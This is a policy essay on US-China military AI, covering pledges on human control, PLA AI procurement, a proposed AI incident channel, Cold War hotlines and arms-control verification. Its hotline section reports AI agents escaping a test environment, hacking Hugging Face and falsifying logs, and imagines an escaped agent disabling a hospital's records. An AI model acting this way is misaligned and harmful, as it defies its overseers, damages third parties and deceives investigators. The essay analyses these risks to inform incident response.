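OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. The clause it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on the Pentagon's own rules, which Hegseth can rewrite. According to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the Pentagon also planned to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks.

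The episode is better evidence than a speech because the Pentagon gave up a tool that its targeting staff relied on, just as a war was starting, to keep its position. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon wants fully autonomous weapons now, because a government can reasonably refuse to let a contractor decide how it fights even when the two agree on the substance. But officials wanted to stay free to change the rules later, as US diplomats would in Geneva that September. A court could have enforced Anthropic's clause against the Pentagon, whereas the pledge that Bessent described nine months later is not legally binding.

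Congress may impose limits. The House committee's version of the defence policy bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that plans missions and selects targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The extension would cover the quickly approved target lists that the Shenzhen wording allows. Both committees also want Congress to be told about incidents involving military AI, partly because of the dispute with Anthropic.

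### China's "intelligentized" warfare

PLA theorists describe modern war as passing through stages. Engines mechanised it, and networks and precision weapons "informatised" it. In the next stage, which they call intelligentized warfare, militaries would use AI for everything from sensing to striking, and the side that understood the battle sooner would have the advantage. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that this kind of war was on the horizon. In October 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

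According to Pentagon reports since 2022, the PLA's central concept for applying these ideas is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Under it, a network of sensors and software would find weak points in an opponent's forces, such as a communications hub or a fuel depot, and direct precise strikes at them. The aim is to stop the opponent's system from working without destroying all of it. Most of this resembles the US military's own plans.

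Some PLA writers have gone further. In a 2017 study for CNAS, Elsa Kania cited an officer who predicted a battlefield "singularity", when people could no longer keep up with machines and would have to hand over decisions. PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, has also carried articles arguing that commanders must decide while AI assists. These writings indicate what officers may discuss in public, but they are not orders.

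The PLA has a particular reason to want advice from machines. Since about 2015, its newspapers have repeatedly complained about the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, so few of its officers have had the chance to learn these skills in combat. A leader who distrusts his commanders might prefer software, though he might also distrust software that the party can't discipline. Xi's repeated remarks about human control are consistent with such distrust of software.

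China displayed much of its uncrewed equipment in Beijing on 3 September 2025, at a parade marking the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. The equipment included stealthy combat drones, robotic ground vehicles, and submarines at least as long as a bus. A parade is fairly good evidence that a design exists and that the leadership is proud of it, but it doesn't show how well the software works, and some of the vehicles may have been mock-ups.

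Other evidence suggests some of this equipment is moving into service. In November 2025 China's air force released footage of its GJ-11 stealth drone flying beside crewed fighters. The same month the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with a catapult that can launch drones, began sea trials. State television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. Chinese broadcasters choose what to film, and a swarm that flies well over a test range may not when an enemy jams its signals.

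### What the PLA buys

Purchase notices are useful evidence of what the PLA is building, because it writes them to find suppliers and not to impress foreigners. CSET has studied them the longest. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy searched about 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. Most were for ordinary purposes, such as uncrewed vehicles, the analysis of surveillance data and predictive maintenance. They estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is old and rough, and it can't be compared with the Pentagon's $74 billion, which is a budget request largely for drones.

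In a 2025 study of civilian firms that supply the PLA, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were the largest individual winners. But about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies or institutes outside the traditional defence industry, most of them young. China's military therefore gets commercial AI from many small suppliers, much as the Pentagon now gets it from Silicon Valley companies.

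The PLA's procurement notices leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most important ones, and the PLA has made public records harder for foreigners to see. A contract also doesn't show that troops use the product.

Both problems affect the evidence on DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and adapt. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, including a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned a model from its rival Alibaba. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours.

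The tenders are solid evidence that PLA units want these tools. The university's claim is much weaker, because the quality of a battlefield assessment is harder to measure than its speed. Reuters couldn't establish how many of the products the PLA had put into operation. In June 2025, a US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in records of the PLA and its suppliers. That number is larger, but it comes from a less open source.

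In its annual report to Congress published in December 2025, the Pentagon reported that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models. It listed uncrewed weapons, intelligence analysis, help with decisions and cyber operations among the PLA's uses for AI, and judged that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The main value of these annual reports is that they draw on intelligence outsiders can't see, but this also makes them hard to check. The Pentagon has a budget to defend, so its judgements about Chinese intentions deserve more caution than its counts of ships and missiles.

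China announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan ($249 billion) for 2025 but published no separate amount for AI or drones. Most outside estimates of its total military spending are considerably higher.

### The weaknesses that PLA authors admit

Chinese defence experts write frankly about the obstacles the PLA faces. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another CSET study, reviews 59 of their journal articles. Many of the experts worried that the PLA lacked the good data, reliable networks and sensors needed to fight the kind of war its theorists describe. They also complained of poor testing and evaluation, and some argued that the PLA shouldn't field AI systems until commanders could trust them. Several feared that AI could make a crisis escalate.

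Authors who want a bigger research budget have reason to stress problems, just as Pentagon officials have reason to stress Chinese strength. The articles also predate DeepSeek's rise. Still, the problems they describe closely resemble worries that American officers express. The shortage of data is hard to fix, because a military that hasn't fought for decades has few combat records for training software. Hegseth's memo describes two decades of operational data as an American advantage that no other military can match.

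Corruption has added to the trouble. Li Shangfu ran the department that buys the PLA's equipment before he became defence minister, and the party expelled him in 2024 for taking and paying bribes. The same system probably hasn't bought AI carefully, since software is harder to check than a truck.

Chinese diplomats present the country's position differently. A government white paper on arms control, published on 27 November 2025, called on states, and major powers above all, to take a prudent and responsible approach to military AI and to keep weapons systems under human control. It also opposed using AI to seek absolute military dominance, plainly a criticism of the United States. The paper is reliable evidence of what China is willing to say and sign, but it does not commit China to stopping or reducing any of its own programmes, and "under human control" can be read as loosely here as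 in China's definition of unacceptable weapons.

### Pledges beside programmes

If the pledges had limited what either military was building, at least one programme should have changed after a pledge. The table lists the dates of the pledges alongside those of the programmes. It has fewer Chinese entries because the PLA rarely announces when a programme begins.

| Meeting | Commitment on AI | Programmes at about the same time |
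|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Hold talks | In August the Pentagon had launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Three days earlier the Pentagon had named more Replicator systems; the same week China showed the Jiu Tian, a large drone that can release smaller ones, at an air show |
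| Busan, October 2025 | None known | Two days earlier Beijing had published proposals for its five-year plan, which call for faster work on unmanned and intelligent forces |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold a dialogue | In April the Pentagon had asked for about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI Dialogue and incident channel | Six days later Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command |
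| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by the US account | Eleven days later the Pentagon set the command's timetable |

Neither government is known to have changed, delayed or cancelled a programme because of any of these commitments. Several programmes ran into trouble for other reasons. Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands by its August 2025 deadline, largely because of technical and production problems. Funding for the autonomous warfare group is held up in Congress, and the Pentagon lost time replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. In China, purges have removed many of the people in charge of buying weapons.

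This finding is more certain for the United States than for China. American programmes are documented in budget requests, memos and leaks, so a cancellation on diplomatic grounds would probably have become public. The PLA could have shelved a project after Lima without anyone abroad noticing. A pledge might also have discouraged officials from proposing a project at all, which no list of programmes would show. This is a real possibility for nuclear command, where Lima may have helped people who already opposed automation.

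Critics can fairly conclude that the pledges are empty, because each government promised only what its programmes already satisfied and then went on buying. Hegseth's planners didn't need to change their command after Shenzhen, because a person will launch any major operation it supports. On this view, the pledges may do some harm by letting both governments claim restraint while they build weapons that need less and less human attention.

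Officials can answer that the pledges were never meant to limit programmes. Bessent made this argument in his interview, saying the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. The hotline that opened in 1963 is a precedent. The Soviet Union kept enlarging its nuclear arsenal for more than 20 years afterwards, and few people consider the hotline a failure for that reason.

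The defence is strong for the AI Dialogue and the incident channel, which, like the hotline, are ways for the two sides to talk. It is weaker for Shenzhen. Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which sounds like a rule about weapons and their use, and such a rule can fairly be judged by what armies do. Lima falls in between because it set a rule, but for a decision that neither side was trying to automate.

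Following the Shenzhen rule could become a military disadvantage as the programmes mature. Most drones still depend on a radio link to an operator, which jamming, distance or hills can break. Without the link, most of these systems become useless, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. That gives every military that faces jamming a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone, and the United States and China would expect heavy jamming in a war with each other. If a commander lost contact with a swarm, the drones would either abandon the attack or continue without him. The revised version of Directive 3000.09 should indicate which the Pentagon prefers. China has published no equivalent document that would show its preference.

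## Hotlines and warnings of AI incidents

Neither government has given up a weapons programme because of the pledges, so one country's AI system will probably go wrong eventually near the other's forces or inside its networks. The two governments planned their incident channel so that each side could explain a serious AI incident before the other drew its own conclusions. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026).

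A week after his speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public accounts up to early December don't answer these questions or report that the channel has opened.

### From detection to reply

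Before one government could warn the other of an AI incident, someone would have to notice it, the company behind the AI would have to tell its government, and officials would have to judge whether it was serious enough. They would then contact the other capital and wait for a reply. Specialists have suggested how parts of this process could work, and a break-in in July 2026 gives some idea of how long it would take.

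On 11 July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The public had no full account until 26 August, when OpenAI's report came out alongside an independent one by METR, a US organisation that tests AI systems.

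Nearly 700 agents took part, and they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Investigators use logs to reconstruct an attack, so falsified logs slow them down while a rival government would be demanding an explanation. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in the same country and could talk to each other directly. Two companies in rival countries would probably take longer, because each would have to consult lawyers and security officials.

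After a company detects an incident, it has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has parts of such a system. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Under the 15-day rule, a company that learned on 20 July what its agents had done could wait until 4 August. Its report would go to California's emergency officials, who have no channel for contacting Beijing.

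China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting. Most network operators must report a significant incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. But regulators wrote these rules mainly for organisations whose own networks fail or come under attack, so it's less clear what a Chinese laboratory would have to report if its agent broke into someone else's network.

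Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do major physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

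Officials can apply Triolo's test early, because they only need to know that an agent got in, but it could produce so many alerts that nobody reads them carefully. Chan's test would produce fewer, but harm often becomes clear only after days of investigation, when a warning is less useful. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States originally proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. That standard leaves even more to the judgement of whoever is on duty.

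Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might well report an accident, but it would hardly report an attack it had ordered, though it could pass on what it knew about criminals. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Officials would therefore need a rule for bypassing the lower levels, as well as a threshold for using the channel at all.

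Someone also has to send and receive the messages, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. An obvious US host is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. China's nearest equivalent is a loose network of institutes with no evident power over companies. A joint body looks unlikely, because Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

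A useful warning would describe the flaw the agent exploited and the computers it used, so that the victim could shut the agent out. But these details would also show a rival how capable the model was and might help it attack other computers with the same flaw. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

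Least is known about how each country would respond to a warning. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and the side whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless. An AI version would oblige the country of origin to shut down the system and confirm that it had done so, and the other country to acknowledge the warning and name a technical contact.

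### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an AI agent at a US laboratory escapes a test environment on a Friday evening in California and looks for more computing power. It finds a poorly protected server at a provincial hospital in China and changes some settings, which disables the patient records. This is close to Chan's example, so both governments would presumably consider it serious enough.

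It is already Saturday morning in China. The hospital's staff notice the failure within minutes and tell the authorities within hours. By evening, Chinese investigators may have traced the commands to a US cloud company's computers, but they don't know that AI was involved. In October 2025, Beijing accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, so American spies are obvious suspects. The laboratory may not yet have noticed that its agent is missing.

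Beijing would therefore probably have to contact Washington first and ask about the incident. Bessent has described a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, but in this case Beijing would know more than Washington, because the victim is in China. The officials on duty in Washington would need to ask every large US laboratory that night whether one of its agents was loose, and each laboratory would have to be able to check. If Washington answered on Sunday that it didn't know, that would be true, but a guilty government might give the same answer.

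If the laboratory finds its agent on Monday and shuts it down, Washington could tell Beijing that the intrusion came from an American company and that nobody ordered it. The hospital would still need to know which passwords the agent stole and whether it left any software behind. Beijing would want proof that this was an accident, since an intelligence agency caught in a hospital network could use the same excuse. The laboratory could hand over records of the agent's instructions and actions, but these might reveal how it trains its models, and nobody could fully trust an agent's logs after the Hugging Face incident.

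Without a channel, Beijing would have little evidence over the weekend except the American addresses, and might retaliate against a US target. A channel would give it a quick acknowledgement and, by Monday, an admission. The admission would probably persuade Beijing more than the technical evidence, because governments rarely volunteer that one of their companies has damaged a foreign hospital. It would be less convincing if Beijing had asked first and waited two days for an answer.

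### A line run by trade negotiators

The channel grew out of the trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng. Bessent proposed it at their New York session on 20 September, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both summit texts included the channel.

When Bessent travelled to Shenzhen in November, a direct line for AI emergencies was still among the subjects he planned to discuss with He, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The newspaper noted that the talks had so far produced few tangible results.

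The two men's lack of authority over their armed forces would matter most when a military system failed. The Treasury would need permission to disclose what had happened on the Pentagon's classified networks, and He Lifeng would presumably need the PLA's. Both men could pass an urgent message to their presidents, but the officers who had to hold fire would receive it through somebody else.

The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 would probably have fallen outside the channel. The chatbot didn't break into anything or hurt anyone, so none of the triggers that Triolo and Chan suggest would have required a warning. Its error mattered because American officers nearly acted on it, and the Pentagon would have been reluctant to tell Beijing that it had almost boarded a ship by mistake.

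The channel is better suited to civilian accidents that look like military attacks. Cyber incidents are the clearest case, because a victim can't easily tell a runaway commercial AI agent from a foreign intelligence service. Keeping the line separate from the two armed forces may also help. When Beijing cut off military talks in August 2022, it left economic talks off its published list of suspended talks, and the US and Chinese finance chiefs met in Zurich five months later. A channel that belongs to the trade teams might survive a military dispute, though it would be more exposed to a trade dispute.

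### The military lines in 2026

The two countries have separate arrangements for ships, aircraft and crises between their armed forces, most of them many years older than the AI channel. The table shows the status of each arrangement in early December 2026.

| Line | Who talks | Recent contact |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministers | Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart | Call in September 2025; meeting in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025; Hegseth in Beijing with Trump in May 2026 |
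| Theatre commanders | Head of US Indo-Pacific Command and heads of PLA regional commands | Meeting in Canada around the start of September 2026 |
| Maritime safety talks | Officers from both navies and other services | Hawaii in May 2026; Shanghai in November 2026 |
| Crisis communication working group | Defence officials below ministerial level | Washington, 2 and 3 November 2026 |
| Memorandum on crisis communication | The two defence establishments | Under negotiation since September 2026 |

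Contact has clearly increased. In Kuala Lumpur, Hegseth and Dong Jun agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. In May, Hegseth joined Trump's trip to Beijing, the first time since the 1970s that a Pentagon chief had accompanied a president there, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). The meeting in Canada between Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, ended a two-year gap in talks at that level, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

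The maritime talks are the most practical of these contacts. In Shanghai, officers reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air during the year, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The talks ran from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen.

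The crisis working group has been slower. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the South China Morning Post, called the November session the group's first meeting, while China's defence ministry called it the fourth. The Chinese count looks more accurate, since a Pentagon release carried by Defense-Aerospace describes a first session by video in October 2020. There the two sides agreed on the importance of "mechanisms for timely communication during a crisis". Six years later, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*, they agreed on the importance of practical communication measures and discussed additional channels.

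The memorandum could lead to firmer arrangements. China proposed it, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree over how much it should cover, according to Kommersant, which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*. Experts cited in the coverage consider the existing arrangements suitable for tactical incidents, such as a collision, but not for a crisis involving nuclear weapons. On 3 December, *The Korea Times* still described progress as slow.

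Published accounts of these meetings don't mention AI, although uncrewed ships and aircraft will increasingly meet in the waters the meetings cover. The present rules rely heavily on crews talking to each other by radio. In an early case that went fairly well, a Chinese navy vessel picked up a US underwater drone near the Philippines in December 2016, while the drone's mother ship was close by. China returned it after five days of contact between the two governments. That drone was a slow, unarmed glider, and five days would be far too long for a machine that was armed and still choosing targets.

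### Washington and Moscow

The Soviet-American hotlines have the longest record. The two governments set up the first in 1963, after alarming delays in communication during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev's message offering a way out took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and operators sent test messages every hour to check that the link worked.

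The American and Soviet leaders first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages in a week during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, US carrier aircraft flew towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain why, so that Moscow wouldn't mistake the flights for an attack on its Arab allies. War on the Rocks counts 1967 and 1973 as cases in which Washington used the hotline to prevent miscalculation. The 1973 case is weaker evidence, because the United States still put its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces, on heightened alert.

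The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement had a more measurable effect. By a commonly cited count, serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974. Improving relations may account for some of the fall. But naval officers kept meeting every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended most friendly contact. They discussed particular ships and manoeuvres, and both navies wanted to avoid losing sailors in a collision.

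In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Staff there worked around the clock and mostly exchanged routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests. War on the Rocks describes a later step that is similar to the AI channel. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber crises, and on 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the US election.

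The warning reached Moscow, but its effect is hard to judge. Publication of the stolen emails continued until election day, although investigators found no evidence that Russia changed any votes. Obama was complaining about something Putin had presumably approved. Governments can use a hotline to correct a mistake, but they can do little with it about a deliberate act except deliver a threat.

### Washington and Beijing

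When a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan on 1 April 2001, the two countries already had a presidential hotline and an agreement on maritime talks, both from 1998. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. US diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official who would talk to them. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later remarked that in very difficult situations it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone. China released the crew after 11 days, once Washington had written that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death.

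In 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships, and they added rules for aircraft the next year. The rules aren't legally binding, and in 2018 a Chinese destroyer still came within about 40 metres of an American one in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These figures come only from the US, which was trying to put pressure on Beijing. US officials reported fewer such interceptions after military contacts resumed, so the rules may work better when officers are also meeting to discuss them.

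Political quarrels have repeatedly interrupted those meetings. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. China's published list named these meetings, although UA.News describes the cancellation as the suspension of a hotline. China closed one of the forums for preventing accidents while its forces were holding large exercises around the island, which had increased the danger of an accident.

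On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between defence secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. A phone line existed and presumably worked, but Beijing declined the call. Its defence ministry later said that Washington hadn't created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Washington also withheld contact as a signal, by postponing its secretary of state's visit to Beijing.

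That June, Austin sought a meeting with China's defence minister at a conference in Singapore, according to *Austin seeks meeting with China, says 'right time to talk is now'* (Yeo, 2023). Beijing refused, partly because the minister was under US sanctions. On the day of Austin's speech, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Austin spoke to a new Chinese defence minister by video in April 2024, almost 17 months after the two countries' defence chiefs had last held a substantive conversation. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) presents the call as part of a wider reopening.

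The nuclear talks that resumed in November 2023 were even shorter-lived, because Beijing suspended them in July 2024 to protest US arms sales to Taiwan. Two months later, however, China gave Washington some advance notice before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and Pentagon officials welcomed the notice. Beijing was willing to give a practical warning that served its own safety even while it refused to discuss the size of its arsenal.

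The strongest evidence for US-China hotlines comes from October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack in the weeks before the presidential election. On 30 October, the day after the crisis working group's first session ended, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, phoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that no attack was coming. He called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol, and later described both calls to the Senate under oath. It is not known whether China would have acted on its fear, but a faulty AI warning system might produce the same kind of unfounded belief in an imminent attack.

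### A cheap line that may go dead

Critics have a good case that channels with China fail when they are most needed. Beijing refused contact in 2022 and 2023, when relations were at their worst, and restored it once they had improved. Chinese officials have a reason for this besides resentment. They often compare American proposals for crisis lines to a seat belt for a speeding driver, because Washington could send ships and aircraft close to China's coast with less fear of the consequences. China has an interest in not answering if a crisis line leads US forces to take more risks.

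This complaint applies less to an AI channel, which wouldn't make it safer to sail a destroyer past Chinese islands. Either country could be the victim of the other's runaway agent and would want to be warned. Beijing would also have less reason to cut the line as a punishment, because China would lose warnings about threats to its own hospitals. It might still do so, since in 2022 it suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and climate that also served Chinese interests.

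Supporters can reply that a channel needs only a small staff and doesn't limit any weapons, so even occasional success would justify it. They can point to examples such as the *Liberty* incident in 1967, the 2020 calls and the 2024 missile notice. In each case, one side wanted to correct a false impression and the other was willing to listen. AI incidents that really are accidents will often be like this.

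The channel has a less obvious drawback. Once two governments have promised to warn each other, either may take the other's silence as a sign of guilt. If an American agent damaged a Chinese network and no warning came, Beijing might conclude that the attack was deliberate when the company hadn't yet noticed it. At Hugging Face, that misunderstanding could have lasted a week. The two governments could reduce the risk by agreeing that either side may ask about a suspected incident, and that "we are checking" is an acceptable first answer.

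Routine contact would also help. Soviet and American operators exchanged hourly test messages and regular missile notices, so they knew what normal traffic looked like. Most US-China military lines have depended on someone senior agreeing to each call or meeting, which makes refusal easy. If technical staff exchanged minor reports every week, a break in contact would be more noticeable and an urgent message would stand out.

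Experts interviewed by VOA thought exchanging information about recent incidents would be a good enough start. The Hugging Face break-in would be a convenient first case. OpenAI and METR have already published detailed accounts, so Washington would reveal few secrets by explaining it, and Chinese officials could say when in those nine days they would have expected a call.

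## Whether either side could check the other's compliance

If Washington told Beijing that a runaway American AI agent had accidentally damaged a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it. The pledges on human control raise a similar problem, because each government knows what the other has promised but not whether the other's armed forces are keeping the promise. Compliance is much easier to verify for some parts of AI than for others.

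### What inspectors would find

A data centre big enough to train a leading AI model is hard to hide. It can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors who got inside could count the chips and compare the total with the sales records of the few companies that make the most advanced ones. A government might scatter some chips among smaller buildings or buy them from smugglers, but it would still have to hide the physical chips.

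Armed drones are harder to check, because their software determines whether they wait for a person's approval before attacking. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Both are physicists who want a ban on autonomous weapons, so they had no reason to exaggerate how hard a ban would be to check. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that armed forces would consider inspections of their software far too intrusive.

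A weapon's hardware sometimes suggests whether it attacks without a human order. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antennas, so they couldn't wait for an order. But a drone with an antenna may also attack without using it, so a government could conceal an autonomous weapon by leaving the antenna on, and inspectors couldn't confirm that anyone would use it.

Software that recommends targets leaves even fewer traces. Inspectors would see an officer at a screen whether he studied each target for an hour or approved it in 20 seconds.

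### Why states refuse inspectors

A government could in principle let inspectors watch everything, including its software and its officers at work. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that few would, because inspectors would also learn things that would help their own country win a war. In their view, this is why arms control deals are rare, even though arms races are expensive and a deal that kept the same balance of power with fewer weapons would leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why they are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory.

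The two political scientists model this mathematically, with one state that might arm in secret and another that watches. They use τ for the probability that monitoring detects a violation in a given period. The watching state can rely on the deal only if τ reaches some minimum. The watched state can't let τ rise above some maximum, because the watcher would then know enough to gain more from attacking or building up its own forces than from keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, if the watcher needed a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation and the other state could safely allow only enough access for 40 per cent, no inspection scheme would satisfy both.

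Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Land and air forces were harder to watch because conscripts could quickly become soldiers, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Limits on these forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because its stocks of war material were low. France might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany if it had seen what the head of the British navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

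In Iraq, the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein planned to restart his programmes for weapons of mass destruction once sanctions ended, but he had suspended them by 1996. He still obstructed inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had successfully hidden weapons programmes before. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime, which supports Coe and Vaynman's account.

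Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. For the 1987 INF Treaty, American negotiators proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

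Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases were, but not how often the trade-off alone prevented a deal.

Military AI would probably make the trade-off worse. To check whether a drone's software waits for approval, inspectors would have to read code that might also show which vehicles it recognises and by what features, which their government could use to build decoys. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a secretive state more than one where the press already reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the sites. China is closer to the first description and the United States to the second, so Beijing would have more reason to refuse inspections and Washington would need them more. The Pentagon would still be reluctant to let Chinese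 engineers inspect Maven.

### When military and civilian versions look alike

The technology also affects how much inspection a deal needs. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) grades 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the sixteenth century by how recognisable the military version is and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Recognisability depends on the technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert the civilian version to military use. The table gives examples of each combination.

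| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: some treaties, checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material: treaty with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

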